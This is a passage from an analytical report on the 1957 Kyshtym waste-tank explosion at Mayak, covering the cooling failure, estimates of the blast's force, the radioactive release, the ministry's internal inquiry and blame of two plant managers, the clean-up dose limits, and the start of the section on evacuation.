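| Batorshin and Mokrov | No date | Instruments failed, the water supply stopped, and someone violated the cooling rules | Spontaneous ignition |
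| Ondrejcsik and Vass | September 1957 | Temperature control failed and too little water reached the tank | Heating to 330–350 °C |
| StrålevernInfo | 29 September 1957 | Cooling system failed | Rising temperature |

The heat estimate rules out the Norwegian date, unless the tank was already almost dry. It also makes a cooling failure in September very unlikely. Even if the liquid had been boiling on 1 September, decay heat could have removed only about 100 tonnes of water by the 29th, less than half the water in a tank holding 256 cubic metres of solution. Cooling must have been inadequate since about July at the latest. The September date may refer only to the final stage, when the last of the water evaporated and the temperature began to climb.

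If the cooling failed in 1956, a tank that was already full might well have dried out before September 1957. Johnston, in *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste accident, 1957*, an entry in a database of radiation accidents, also writes that the plant shut down the heat exchanger in 1956, but adds that waste was still going into the tank until 10 April 1957. This may explain the timing, because the 172 days between then and the explosion were enough for the tank to boil dry even if half the heat escaped. If Johnston is right, the plant was filling a tank that it knew had no cooling.

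The longer history is therefore more likely, although there is little evidence for the year 1956 or the mistaken calculation. Naseer also writes that the cooling system went unrepaired for a long time. Batorshin and Mokrov, writing for the plant, do not mention a calculation. Their phrase "violation of the tank cooling regime" could mean that an operator neglected a valve or that a manager accepted an uncooled tank, and the ministry's inquiry had to decide whom to blame.

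The date the cooling failed matters for judging oversight because it determines how much time anyone had to step in. If it failed in September, an inspector would have had a few weeks at most to discover it, and the main criticism would be of the design. If it failed in 1956, people at the plant knew for a year that a tank of high-level waste had no cooling, and they relied on their own colleagues' calculation that this was safe. Someone who did not answer to the plant could have asked to see that calculation. The total heat can be worked out in a few lines, but how much of it escapes is harder to calculate, and the specialists may have gone wrong there. A second opinion would have taken little effort, but none of the accounts mentions one.

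The plant may also have had a way to restore the cooling before the explosion. After the explosion wrecked the cooling system for the whole store, workers drilled boreholes into the store and inserted water pipes and temperature sensors. The plant first covered the drilling spots with up to 1.5 metres of clean soil to protect the workers from radiation. Batorshin and Mokrov report that the restoration took two to three months. The soil around the store was presumably much cleaner in 1956, so drilling should have been easier then. It would still have cost money and interrupted the use of the tank, and the calculation gave the managers a reason to do nothing.

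Tolstikov and Kuznetsov conclude in *Kyshtym Radiation Accident of 1957* (2018) that haste, excessive administration and strict secrecy kept the industry from solving its problems systematically. The history of C-3 fits this conclusion. When the cooling water became contaminated, the plant reduced cooling, and when a heat exchanger failed, the plant kept operating without it. Each decision made the storage facility more dependent on instruments that were failing.

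### What set off the salts

The temperature of the salts is usually estimated at 330–350 °C. This is probably a later reconstruction, because the instruments that should have measured it had failed. According to Batorshin and Mokrov, laboratory tests on simulated waste later showed that the dry residue ignites at 340 °C, which would mean that the explosion needed no spark.

Kabakchi and colleagues found somewhat higher temperatures. They heated samples of about 100 milligrams of mixed sodium nitrate and acetate and recorded when the samples began to give off heat. A mixture with 3.74 nitrate units per acetate unit reacted strongly at 385 °C, and one with 14.6 reacted weakly at 370 °C. In their account, nitrates and acetates collected at the surface of the waste, where a chance spark from a faulty instrument set them off.

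The two versions are more similar than they seem. Dry salt conducts heat poorly, so the middle of a large mass could have been much hotter than the rest and reached 385 °C first. Radioactive decay was also still heating the salts. A spark may have determined exactly when the tank exploded, but a tank in that state would probably have exploded soon anyway.

Tank 14 exploded at 16:20 local time. The blast destroyed the tank and damaged the covers of cell 13 beside it and cell 7 opposite. It threw the roughly 160-tonne concrete lid about 25 metres. Naseer reports that the blast also destroyed a brick wall in a building 200 metres away. Brown describes a column of radioactive dust and smoke that rose half a mile.

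### Calculating the force

A laboratory measurement of the heat from the salts can give an estimate of the explosion's force. In its simplest balanced form, the reaction that Kabakchi and colleagues consider most probable is:

CH₃COONa + 4 NaNO₃ → 2 CO₂ + 1.5 H₂O + 0.5 Na₂O + 4 NaNO₂

Each unit of sodium acetate needs four atoms of oxygen to burn completely. Four units of sodium nitrate supply one atom each and become sodium nitrite. The reaction produces hot carbon dioxide and steam, which create the pressure. Any nitrate beyond this proportion only absorbs heat, so the ratio of nitrate to acetate, written *x*, largely determines how violently the mixture reacts.

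For *x* of 4 or more, the article puts the heat at 822.6 − 50.6*x* kilojoules per kilogram. TNT releases 4,520. Dividing one by the other gives the equivalent weight of TNT, *W*, for *m* tonnes of dry salt. A second formula gives the height of the cloud, *H*, from a partly buried explosion:

W = 0.011 × m × (16.25 − x) tonnes

H = 0.85 × W^0.2 kilometres

One line of the printed article divides by the bracketed term in the first formula, but the results in the article's table come from multiplying by it. The calculation for 30 tonnes of salt follows.

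- With *x* = 4, W = 0.011 × 30 × 12.25 ≈ 4.0 tonnes, and H = 0.85 × 4.0^0.2 ≈ 1.1 kilometres.
- With *x* = 8.68, W = 0.011 × 30 × 7.57 ≈ 2.5 tonnes, and H = 0.85 × 2.5^0.2 ≈ 1.0 kilometre.

The article's own range is 2.4–4.1 tonnes. Its calculated pressure inside a closed 300-cubic-metre tank is about 9 megapascals for the first mixture and 6 for the second. A metre of concrete presses down with only about 0.02 megapascals, so even these small explosions could easily have thrown off the lid. With *x* = 21, there is so much nitrate that the mixture does not explode.

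These results depend heavily on the inputs. The heat formula is essentially a straight line through measurements on two tiny samples, and the 30 tonnes is an assumption. The composition is also uncertain. The maximum concentrations given by Cochran and colleagues correspond to an *x* of only about 1.2, a mixture with far more fuel than any the formula covers.

### How strong was the explosion?

Other estimates are much higher, and most of them come with little explanation.

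| Force, tonnes of TNT | Where it appears | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4–4.1 | Kabakchi and colleagues | Heat from laboratory samples, scaled up to 30 tonnes of salt |
| 5–10 | A 1992 study by O. Bukharin, as reported by Kabakchi and colleagues | No basis given |
| 25–29 | Minsredmash commission, 11 October 1957, as reported in *The Secret Plant "Mayak"* | No basis given |
| 8–170 | Modern estimates reported in *The Secret Plant "Mayak"* | Damage to the nearby part of the site |
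| 70–100 | Cochran and colleagues; Naseer | No basis given |

The chemistry of the waste makes the highest estimates of the explosion's size hard to accept. Several accounts put the waste in the tank at 70–80 tonnes, so an explosion equal to 70–100 tonnes of TNT would require the salts to be about as powerful as TNT by weight. The sample that reacted most strongly released about a seventh as much heat as TNT, but a tenth of a gram in a laboratory may react less completely than tonnes of salt under a concrete lid. If the reaction above released all its heat, the best mixture would be about a third as powerful as TNT, and 70–80 tonnes of it would equal 23–26 tonnes of TNT, close to the figure from the ministry's commission. This is not a strict upper limit, because nitrate can also break down further, to nitrogen, and release more heat.

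The broken wall is evidence against the lowest estimates of the explosion's size. At 200 metres, 4 tonnes of TNT on open ground would raise the air pressure by about a tenth of an atmosphere, which breaks windows but would not normally destroy a sound brick wall. With 25 tonnes, the pressure would rise by about a quarter of an atmosphere, which might destroy such a wall.

The height of the cloud is a poor guide to the force of the explosion. It depends on the fifth root of the force, so an observer who underestimated the height by a fifth would underestimate the force by two-thirds. The reported height of about 1 kilometre is therefore only weak evidence for a small explosion, even though the formula above gives about 2 kilometres for 100 tonnes. A force of between 10 and 30 tonnes best fits the evidence from the wall and the chemistry. The commission's figure falls within that range and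 dates from less than two weeks after the explosion, when its members could have inspected the damage, but this report has the figure only second-hand.

### What the explosion released

The explosion threw out 20 million curies, of which the wind carried away 2 million and the other 18 million fell on the plant's site, mostly close to the tank. Vasilenko and colleagues report that dose rates around the waste store the next day were 360–1,000 R an hour, enough to give a person a fatal dose in about an hour.

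The first official Soviet statements gave only the smaller number. In June 1989 the news agency Tass put the discharge at around 2 million curies and compared it with 50 million at Chernobyl, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits '57 N-blast at weapons plant*. ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopaedia, gives the same figure in its summary of the Soviet report to the International Atomic Energy Agency that July. The figure was the relevant one for villagers downwind, but it was only a tenth of the total release and left out the radioactivity that fell among the plant's workers, soldiers and prisoners.

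Batorshin and Mokrov list the contents of the tank. In the table, each parent substance appears with the short-lived product of its decay.

| Substance | Share of activity | Half-life of the parent | Carried off the site, curies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerium-144 and praseodymium-144 | 65.8% | 285 days | 1,316,000 |
| Zirconium-95 and niobium-95 | 24.8% | 64 days | 496,000 |
| Strontium-90 and yttrium-90 | 5.4% | 29 years | 54,000 (strontium alone) |
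| Ruthenium-106 and rhodium-106 | 3.7% | 1 year | 74,000 |
| Caesium-137 and barium-137m | 0.35% | 30 years | 7,000 |
| Plutonium | 0.0043% | 24,000 years (plutonium-239) | 86 |

More than nine-tenths of the radioactivity came from cerium, zirconium and their decay products, which mostly decayed within a few years. Cochran and colleagues write that the total activity fell tenfold in the first three years. By 1993 strontium-90 and yttrium-90, a small part of the original release, made up 99.3 per cent of what was left, which is why strontium-90 density became the measure of contaminated land.

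Naseer describes the contamination as mainly caesium-137 and strontium-90, as do Ondrejcsik and Vass. This is wrong for the first months, and caesium was never a main contaminant. Fission produces similar activities of the two, but the waste in tank 14 had several times more strontium than caesium because the plant had removed most of the caesium.

Plutonium made up a tiny share of the tank's radioactivity, but plutonium-239 decays so slowly that the roughly 860 curies in the tank would weigh about 14 kilograms. Ondrejcsik and Vass put its share of the radioactivity at 0.002 per cent, which would be about 6 kilograms. About nine-tenths of the plutonium stayed on the site.

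The cloud moved north-east and reached the area of Kamensk-Uralsky after four hours and Tyumen after eleven.

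## The ministry's inquiry into its own accident

Minsredmash investigated the explosion through its own commission, which worked at Mayak and dated its conclusion 11 October 1957, twelve days after the event. Slavsky then reported to the Communist Party's Central Committee, which in practice stood above the ministries, that the main culprits were two managers of the radiochemical plant. Later research supports the ministry's finding on the physical cause, but its account of who was responsible is much weaker because several of the causes originated above the two managers' level.

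### Twelve days at Mayak

Only fragments of the commission's findings are available. *The Secret Plant "Mayak"* gives the date of its conclusion and its estimate of the explosion's force, and Slavsky's memorandum to the Central Committee summarises the commission's view of who was to blame. The fragments do not name the chairman or the members, so it is unclear how many of them worked for the ministry. Some may have been chemists from research institutes.

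The commission's members could have seen little of the tank, which the explosion had destroyed. Batorshin and Mokrov report that the dose rate 100 metres away was still 360 R an hour three to five days later. At that rate, a person would have reached the emergency yearly limit of 25 R in about four minutes. The radiochemical plant's main buildings, some two kilometres away, were far cleaner. The commission therefore probably relied on operating records, interviews, calculations and the visible damage.

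The ministry also had to find out quickly whether lost cooling had caused the explosion, because the same thing could have happened again in the next cell. The explosion had broken the cooling for the whole store, which had room for 19 more tanks. Workers needed two to three months to finish restoring the cooling, and a full tank with as much decay heat as tank 14 would take a little over two months to boil dry. If any of the other tanks were that hot, there was little time to spare.

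Kabakchi and colleagues list other possible explanations that the American scientists considered in 1980, including a small nuclear chain reaction that overheated the waste, a solvent fire, a steam explosion, and hydrogen that radiation had split from the water. The Americans thought it most likely that damage to the cooling or another safety system let the waste overheat, and that its nitrogen salts then reacted with organic matter or exploded by themselves.

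The Americans reached nearly the same conclusion as the ministry had in 1957, without access to the site or the ministry's papers, which is good evidence that the inquiry was technically competent. The commission's estimate of the force, 25–29 tonnes of TNT, is also plausible, but the range is suspiciously narrow. Its upper end is only 16 per cent above its lower end, while the modern estimates in the same presentation differ by a factor of about 20. The commission may have used a single method and trusted it too much.

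### Whom Slavsky blamed

In his memorandum, Slavsky wrote that the head of the radiochemical plant and its chief engineer had committed "a gross violation of the technological regulations" for storing radioactive solutions. He also signed an internal ministry order that attributed the explosion to insufficient cooling, which had let the tank heat up until its contents reacted with each other. Experiments at Mayak's Central Plant Laboratory later confirmed this. They may be the same tests on simulated waste that gave the ignition temperature of 340 °C.

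The ministry removed M. A. Demyanovich, the director of Mayak as a whole, who ranked one level above the two managers in the memorandum. It punished no one above him. N. A. Semenov, Mayak's chief engineer, went on to lead the clean-up headquarters. Churin, the deputy minister who had once directed Mayak, was still in office the following June.

The memorandum, the order and the removal are documented, although this report relies on short extracts from the first two. The story that Demyanovich took all the blame is harder to assess. It may describe a generous act, or it may be a polite account of a dismissal. Either way, it suited the ministry, because a director who accepted the blame gave nobody a reason to ask who had approved the store's design.

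Slavsky was new to the post. *Efim Slavsky*, an online biographical entry, dates his appointment to 24 July 1957, 67 days before the explosion, and names Mikhail Pervukhin as his predecessor. Zavenyagin was minister until the end of 1956, so if the plant shut off the tank's heat exchanger that year, as Kabakchi and colleagues report, the tank stood without it under at least three ministers. Slavsky could fairly have argued that he had inherited the problem, but he had also worked at Mayak and helped to decide where its waste should go.

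The Central Committee did not answer to Minsredmash and could dismiss its minister, so in this case it could have served as an outside check. But it had to rely on a memorandum in which the minister himself named the cause of the accident and the people responsible.

### Did the managers break the rules?

The case against the plant's head and chief engineer is strong if the plant did leave tank 14 uncooled for more than a year because of a wrong calculation. It is even stronger if waste was still going into the tank in April 1957. The two managers were the people best placed to stop this, since they could have ordered their staff to empty the tank or restore its cooling.

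"Violation" is a puzzling word for this decision, though, because the plant first had specialists calculate whether leaving the tank uncooled was safe. The calculation suggests that the plant considered the uncooled tank a justified exception and had not simply neglected the rules. Whether it was a violation depends on what the regulations required and who could grant exceptions.

The known part of the memorandum also does not establish whether the plant broke regulations by cooling the tanks only some of the time. If the regulations required continuous cooling, the plant was breaking them across the whole store because it lacked treatment capacity that the ministry could have paid for. If the ministry had approved periodic cooling, the rules themselves allowed a dangerous practice, and the violation must have been more specific to tank 14.

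Mayak's own specialists have since moved away from the 1957 wording. In 2013 Batorshin and Mokrov attributed the accident to technical failures and a violation of the cooling regime, and put the failures first. Vasilenko and colleagues, some of whom work at Mayak, mention only technical faults in the cooling system. Their paper is about radiation doses and has only one sentence on the cause, so little should be read into the omission. Still, neither work repeats the charge against the two managers.

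### Causes above the radiochemical plant

The radiochemical plant's managers did not create most of the conditions that made tank 14 dangerous. The table compares those conditions with the known parts of Slavsky's memorandum and order.

| Cause | Who could have removed it | In the known findings? | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little cooling in tank 14 | Managers of the radiochemical plant | Yes, as the main cause | Workers restored cooling to the store |
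| Heat exchangers that nobody could repair | The store's designers and the ministry | No | New water pipes went in through boreholes |
| Instruments that radiation put out of reach | The store's designers and the ministry | No | New temperature sensors went in through boreholes |
| Too little capacity to treat cooling water | Mayak's management and the ministry | No | Unclear |
| A stability calculation with no known outside review | Mayak's management and the ministry | No | A separate state nuclear inspectorate, in 1983 |
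| Pressure to keep producing plutonium | The ministry and the government | No | Production continued during the clean-up |

The commission's full conclusion may well have discussed the design of the store. The engineers who replaced the cooling pipes and temperature sensors within months must have understood that the original ones were inadequate. If so, the ministry knew about the design faults and fixed some of them, while its minister told the Party that two plant managers were the main culprits. This would have helped the ministry, because repairs could go ahead without anyone having to ask who had ordered and accepted a store whose heat exchangers could not be repaired.

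That question would have led the inquiry to senior officials. The store had opened in 1953, the year the ministry was formed, after a commission set up by Zavenyagin advised concentrating the waste. Zavenyagin was dead by October 1957, but other officials who had overseen Mayak in those years now held senior posts in the ministry.

Production pressure is the hardest of these causes to prove. Ondrejcsik and Vass write that the plant's single priority was to produce plutonium quickly and on a large scale, and that military pressure led its operators to ignore safety rules. They attribute the disaster to a series of human omissions. Their account fits the plant's early history, especially the reactor repair of 1949, but they cite no order or target from 1956 or 1957 that made anyone leave tank 14 uncooled.

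Events after the explosion are better evidence of the ministry's priorities. Vasilenko and colleagues write that the accident greatly complicated production but did not stop it. Batorshin and Mokrov's list of first actions puts restoring the damaged store first and routine production second, ahead of the radiation protection of staff and population. The order of a list on a slide may mean little, and some of the work could not safely stop, since hot waste and irradiated uranium need attention even if plutonium production ends. But continuing production meant making more high-level waste while the plant was still repairing the store that held it.

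### What changed in waste storage

The emergency repairs restored the store's cooling, monitoring and ventilation. Mayak later cleaned the complex and shut it down. By 2013, according to Batorshin and Mokrov, the exploded tank was filled with grout, the two damaged tanks with clay, and the rest with clean water. Russia planned to decommission the complex under a federal programme for 2016–2025.

The chemistry of the waste was slower to change. Kabakchi and colleagues write that the Soviet Union was still using the acetate process in the 1960s. The plant therefore went on producing waste that was safe only while it stayed wet and cool. A different separation process would have kept acetate out of the waste, but the plant would have had to rebuild a production line that was making plutonium for weapons.

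By the early 1990s the plant handled its waste differently. Cochran and colleagues describe how it evaporated high-level waste and then bound it in hydroxides and ferrocyanides, which hardly dissolve. It kept the concentrate in stainless-steel tanks with instruments, inside metal-lined canyons of reinforced concrete. These tanks were better monitored than the old store, but the hazard remained, because ferrocyanide can also react violently with nitrate when the mixture is dry and hot. The amount of waste had also grown, and in 1991 the plant held at least 976 million curies in solution, nearly fifty times the contents of tank 14.

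Turning the waste into glass is a more lasting remedy, because glass has no water to lose and no acetate to burn. Soviet researchers began to develop such methods in the mid-1950s, so the idea predates the inquiry. They tried heating the waste into a dry powder and then melting it into glass, and they also tried feeding liquid waste straight into a ceramic melter. Cochran and colleagues date Mayak's vitrification programme to 1967, ten years after the explosion. By May 1992 the programme had turned 60 million curies into glass, equal to about 6 per cent of what was still in solution the year before. The plant could then make a tonne of glass a day, and the backlog would take about ten years to clear.

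In 2013 Batorshin and Mokrov concluded that heat-generating waste should always be cooled and monitored, and that its dry residue should not be able to burn or explode. Their other safety lessons concern the response to an accident: a centralised emergency system, safe operation of the rest of the plant, and the operator's involvement in radiation surveys. None of the lessons covers who should check a plant's calculations or investigate its accidents. The abstract of their 2018 article, *Experience and the results of emergency management of the 1957 accident*, also concentrates on the aftermath.

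Kabakchi and colleagues argued in 1995 that designers of a radiochemical plant should work out possible accidents before it opens, as designers of nuclear power stations already did. Their experiments needed only tiny samples of salt, so a laboratory could have done much the same work before the store opened in 1953. They cite an attempt, published in 1994, to compile a register of possible accidents at nuclear fuel plants. Specialists were still describing this work as a task to be done nearly four decades after tank 14 exploded.

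### What an outside investigator could have found

An investigator from outside the ministry could have done more with the paperwork. The regulations for the store would have shown whether periodic cooling was allowed. Records of the stability calculation would have shown who made it, who accepted it and what they assumed about heat escaping into the concrete. Letters between Mayak and Moscow might have shown whether the plant had asked for more treatment capacity, and whether the ministry knew that instruments in the store had failed. An outsider would probably not have improved on the physics or the chemistry, because the people who understood the waste worked in the weapons programme and the evidence in the ground was too radioactive for anyone to examine closely.

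The Health Ministry's closed inspectorate also deserved scrutiny. It enforced sanitary norms that governed exposure to radiation, and an inspector could have applied them all without considering whether a waste tank might explode. If nobody outside the plant was responsible for reviewing the tanks, dismissing a director could not fix that gap in Soviet oversight.

Independence alone would not have guaranteed a better verdict, as the Chernobyl investigations later showed. In 1986 an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, relying heavily on what Soviet officials told it, mainly blamed the reactor's operators. In 1992 the group revised its report and gave much more weight to the reactor's design. An outsider at Mayak who saw only what the ministry chose to show might likewise have endorsed the case against the two managers. Investigators would have needed the right to demand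 documents and question staff as much as they needed independence, and staff would have needed protection from the ministry that employed them.

Britain also held an internal inquiry when it chose William Penney, a leading scientist in its weapons programme, to investigate the Windscale reactor fire of October 1957. But the Soviet findings stayed secret, so no engineer outside the closed system could dispute them. The claim that the plant's specialists had miscalculated became public only in July 1989, almost 32 years after the ministry's commission finished its work.

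## The clean-up of the plant and the ministry's own dose limits

The cloud from tank 14 crossed six of Mayak's plants, a barracks settlement and a prison camp. Minsredmash kept producing plutonium while it cleaned the site, and it set the radiation limits for both production and clean-up workers. For the most contaminated areas, it raised the ordinary daily limit sixteenfold.

Slavsky, who approved the clean-up plan, had also chaired a commission on the causes of the explosion. Vasilenko and colleagues list its report, dated 3 October 1957, among their archival sources. They also list a ministry commission's report of 25 November, so there were reports both before and after the conclusion of 11 October.

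### Who was under the cloud

The explosion came on a warm, dry Sunday afternoon, and most of the about 5,100 people in the cloud's path were off duty. They were military builders, soldiers who did construction work, and their barracks stood 3 to 3.5 kilometres from the tank. Soldiers of the guard unit lived in the same settlement, and the prison camp was about as close.

| Group | People | External dose on 29–30 September | Source of the figure |
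|---|---|---|---|
| Guards on duty outside two of the plants | 10 | 100–150 R | Calculated |
| Military builders | 3,115 | 107 R | Calculated |
| Prisoners | 1,002 | 79 R | Calculated |
| Other soldiers of the guard unit | 730 | 52 R | Calculated |
| Firefighters on duty | 22 | 27 R | Calculated |
| Shift staff inside the plants | 228 | 0.1–1.5 R | Mostly film badges |

The article's conclusions give 3,845 builders, a number that apparently includes the 730 guards. The number without the guards fits the reported collective dose (the sum of everyone's doses) of about 457,000 person-roentgens. Including them would raise the dose to about 530,000.

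Being indoors greatly reduced exposure. At Plant 24, a reactor plant, the 42 people working inside received 0.2–0.6 R during their shift, while four guards posted around it received 100 R each. The barracks, however, gave little protection, and the soldiers there had no respirators. Anyone in the open at the barracks or the camp also breathed in enough radioactive dust to give the lungs about 0.53 Sv. The soldiers' clothes were so contaminated that only an instrument meant for strong radiation could measure them, and its readings reached about 0.7 R an hour.

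Brown writes that the plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency, that its leaders were out of town and later turned up at the Moscow circus, and that prisoners in nearby barracks were left where they were. According to the plant's archives, staff measured the site that night, restricted traffic, stopped construction and withdrew the guard posts from the contaminated strip. They finished moving the soldiers and prisoners to uncontaminated ground on 30 September.

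The two accounts are consistent if the prisoners were left at the camp only for the first few hours. The dose rate there was 15–18 R an hour, so 79 R corresponds to about five hours in the open, or longer under a roof. A full day outdoors would have meant at least 360 R, which can kill. But this does not prove that the prisoners left within hours, because whoever calculated the 79 R had to assume a departure time.

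Evacuating the builders within two hours would have limited their external dose to about 36 R. This would have done more good than anything the ministry did later, because more than half of the collective dose from the accident and the clean-up on the site came in those first hours.

### Measured and reconstructed doses

The soldiers and prisoners had no dosimeters. Their doses were estimated in the early 1990s, when veterans of Mayak's dosimetry service and staff of the Ozyorsk biophysics institute searched the archives and worked out methods for people without measurements. They combined the dose rates on the ground with the time people had spent outdoors and in buildings, and allowed for how well each type of building blocked gamma rays. This gave an average for each group, so all 3,115 builders have the same estimate of 107 R, although a man who spent the evening outside must have received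 more than one who stayed in.

Many real measurements exist for the clean-up itself. Workers wore film badges that could register from 0.05 to 25 R, with an error of about 30 per cent. A lead strip on the case corrected for the film's oversensitivity to weaker gamma rays, and Vasilenko and colleagues put the remaining error from that cause at no more than 10 per cent.

The larger problem was that people travelled through the contaminated site without badges, which they collected only when they reached the changing rooms. Everyone at Plant 37, another reactor plant, had to cross the middle of the contaminated strip before and after each shift. In the first days, a single crossing gave 0.32 R. Over the last quarter of 1957, the crossings added up to a calculated 3.3 R per person, more than the 2.7 R that the badges recorded at work.

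Temporary workers are the other gap in the dose records. Mayak brought in about 20,000 military and civilian builders between 1957 and 1959 and has recorded doses for 13,704 of them. Nobody can now calculate doses for the remaining 6,300 or so, because there is no record of where and when they worked. The archive searches also found no doses for the drivers who carried people and loads across the site. The Kennan Institute's *Plutopia*, a summary of a 2013 talk by Brown, says the temporary workers who cleaned up at Mayak and at Hanford, its American counterpart, "were not monitored at all". In this clean-up, that was true of the 6,300 but not of the builders with recorded doses.

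### Soil, water and continued production

The clean-up headquarters worked around the clock. It formed detachments of builders and plant staff and gave them bulldozers, graders, excavators, dump trucks and fire engines. Around the waste store, they buried the contamination in place under 93,500 cubic metres of clean soil, 1–2 metres deep in the worst places. That is enough soil to cover about six hectares to a depth of 1.5 metres. The machines worked forward from soil already laid, so they never had to drive onto contaminated ground.

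Elsewhere on the site, graders scraped the surface off dirt roads and the verges of concrete ones. Bulldozers pushed another 5–10 centimetres of soil 25–30 metres back from the road. Firefighters hosed down roads and roofs, and repair crews replaced window glass, bricked up windows and laid wooden walkways. Staff closed the canteens at the plant gates and washed them out. Some of this work was urgent because the weather could spread the contamination. On 12 October a strong south-easterly wind shifted the western edge of the contaminated strip a considerable distance.

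By 30 March 1958 the dose rate around the store had fallen by a factor of 500. Zirconium-95 and niobium-95 gave off most of the gamma rays, and a rough estimate from the contents of the tank suggests that radioactive decay alone would have cut the dose rate only about fivefold in six months. Most of the remaining reduction was due to the soil. Workers finished decontaminating the plants at the end of 1959, when the dose rate at workplaces was mostly below 0.001 R an hour.

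Vasilenko and colleagues put the number of people who took part at about 38,500. This figure is often used for the size of the clean-up workforce, but it is probably too high. It includes the people caught under the cloud, among them two units of military builders who never worked on the clean-up. In their breakdown by group, Vasilenko and colleagues also add together the staff numbers for 1957, 1958 and 1959, so a chemist who stayed at the radiochemical plant throughout is counted three times. The number of separate people, including those under the cloud, was probably nearer 30,000.

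### Order No. 560

After the explosion, Minsredmash issued Order No. 560, which overrode the daily limit in the 1954 norms. The order set the highest limits for Plant 25 (the radiochemical plant), Plant 35 (a second radiochemical plant, still under construction) and Plant 45 (which made radioisotopes).

| | 1954 norms | Order No. 560: Plants 25, 35 and 45 | Order No. 560: rest of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
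| Daily limit | 0.05 R | 0.8 R | 0.2 R |
| Cumulative limit | 15 R a year, or 25 R in an accident | Removal from the work at 25 R | 15 R a year |
| Shifts at the daily limit before reaching it | 300 (for 15 R) | 31 | 75 |

At 0.8 R per shift, a worker would reach the 25 R emergency limit in about 31 shifts, or a little over five weeks on a six-day week. Staff who reached 25 R moved to clean work for three months and then had to return to their old jobs. If their count started again at zero, they could have reached 25 R three times in a year. It is unclear whether the order allowed this, but the highest recorded doses at Plant 25 were 53 R in 1958 and 47 R in 1959, about twice what the norms permitted even in an accident.

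The plant could not keep to the new daily limit either. In October 1957, 816 of the 1,704 monitored workers at Plant 25 received more than 0.8 R in a shift. Dosimetrists called them "signallers". Their number fell to 268 of 1,773 in November and 126 of 1,746 in December. Doses on most shifts must have been far below the limit, because the average worker there received 6.4 R in the whole quarter. But at least one person received 93 R in those three months, so the rule about removing workers at 25 R sometimes failed badly.

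Almost everyone in the builders' clean-up detachments received nearly the 25 R limit and then left. Civilians moved to clean work, and the army discharged the soldiers, who went home. Each month in 1958, the headquarters used between 1,500 and 3,000 builders and replaced 200 to 500 of them because they had reached the limit. The 1,500 monitored builders at Plant 35 averaged 24 R that year, and one received 78 R.

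### Was an emergency limit justified?

Some emergency limit was unavoidable. Under the ordinary norm, nobody could have walked to Plant 37 in the first days, let alone worked there. In the worst parts of Plant 25's production area, where the dose rate was 8 R an hour, a person would have reached a limit of 0.05 R in 22 seconds. A limit of 0.8 R allowed six minutes, long enough to close a valve or read an instrument. A very low limit can also increase the total harm, because the same job then takes more people and each of them receives a dose on the way in and out.

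The ministry's figure of 25 R was already in the national norms, and later authorities have chosen about the same figure. In March 2011, Japan raised its limit for emergency workers at the Fukushima nuclear power station to 0.25 Sv, roughly equal to 25 R. In Japan, however, the health and labour ministry changed the limit, rather than the company that ran the power station.

The ministry that set the dose limit at Mayak also needed the plant's plutonium, and this probably affected what the limit covered. Order No. 560 applied to all the staff of the three plants as well as to the people who came to clean them. An operator on the ordinary production line could therefore receive 0.8 R in a day for work unrelated to the emergency. Restoring cooling to the other waste tanks was urgent, but much of the routine production could probably have been postponed.

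Plant 35 is an even clearer case, because it was not yet running (it opened in 1959) and had no hot waste of its own to look after. The builders who worked there received about 58,500 person-roentgens over the three years, nearly a quarter of the recorded total for all builders. Waiting would have reduced their doses considerably, since decay alone cut the gamma radiation about fivefold in the first six months. The ministry could have justified covering the bare ground quickly, to stop the wind from spreading the contamination, but not hurrying the construction and fitting-out of a new plant.

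The timing of the doses also counts against the ministry. Only about 15 per cent of the clean-up workers' collective dose came in the last three months of 1957, when the danger was greatest. About 70 per cent came in 1958, mostly from thousands of builders at Plant 25, who averaged 18 R each. By then the ministry had had months to plan, yet it was still exposing workers under the allowance for accidents. Someone outside the ministry could have required it to justify each large job and set an end date for the emergency limit. Vasilenko and colleagues mention no approval of the order by the Health Ministry, whose inspectors were responsible for enforcing the norms.

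The article itself views the clean-up more favourably. Doctors registered only a few cases of chronic radiation sickness among the clean-up workers they monitored in Ozyorsk, which the article attributes to careful organisation and protective equipment. The equipment, particularly the respirators, must have helped. But the monitoring covered people in the city, while the soldiers who had reached 25 R went home to other parts of the country. The count also leaves out acute cases, and Brown writes that several dozen people with radiation poisoning went to the local hospital after the explosion.

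### Inside Chelyabinsk-40

Permanent employees, unlike the soldiers and prisoners, could leave. Rumours spread through the city, people had seen fallout coming down, and about 3,000 employees gave up their well-paid jobs in the following months, according to Brown. Managers spent 11 million roubles on assuring residents that the city was safe. Two months before the explosion, they had said that resettling everyone along the Techa would cost about nine times as much.

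The number of monitored workers at Plant 25, the most dangerous plant, rose by 42 between October and December 1957 and grew again in 1958, despite the resignations. Either the ministry replaced people very quickly or most of those who left had worked elsewhere.

Besides reassuring people, the managers tried to keep contamination out of the city. Guards at the gates turned back highly contaminated vehicles, and the Central Plant Laboratory sent staff to take measurements in the city. Managers also banned soldiers and temporary clean-up workers from entering. This protected residents from contamination carried in on boots and clothing, but it also kept the most heavily exposed people out of the best-supplied town in the area. According to a Physics World review of Brown's book, the city had separated its permanent workforce from conscripts and prisoners since its early years.

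Brown judges that the measures worked. Valued employees stopped leaving, and some who had left asked to come back after seeing the empty shops outside. Good living conditions probably did as much as the checkpoints to keep people in the city. According to the Kennan Institute's summary of her talk, residents of the two plutonium cities knew very well how much worse off they could be if they lost their places. For a few months, managers had kept the city clean because they risked losing skilled staff, and no inspector is known to have made them do it. That risk did not help the builders, who could not resign and were easy to replace.

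The builders still depended on the plant after the clean-up. *Elimination of the consequences of radiation accidents in the Urals* (Tolstikov and Bochkareva, 2016) explains that when the state later introduced benefits for clean-up workers, applicants needed Mayak or the construction organisation to confirm that they had taken part. Many wrote to the personnel departments to ask for this. The state archive in Chelyabinsk holds more than 200 such complaints, known as "letters of the victims". Thousands of builders had never had a badge, so the plant had no dose on file for them.

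## Evacuation, food control and the villages that stayed

The radioactivity released from Mayak on 29 September 1957 fell on farmland in the middle of the harvest. That night the plant's dosimetrists measured gamma radiation along the path of the cloud, up to 105 kilometres away, so by morning the managers could tell which villages were worst affected. People in those villages stayed for at least another week, and most of the people the state eventually moved stayed for eight months or longer.

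### The first two weeks

*Radiation Protection Strategies for ensuring radiation safety of the population* (Kiselev, Akleyev and colleagues, 2013), a presentation by Russia's federal medical-biological agency, gives early readings for several villages. The table converts them to a person's exposure over 24 hours outdoors.

| Village | 30 September, R a day | 16 October, R a day | 20 October, R a day |
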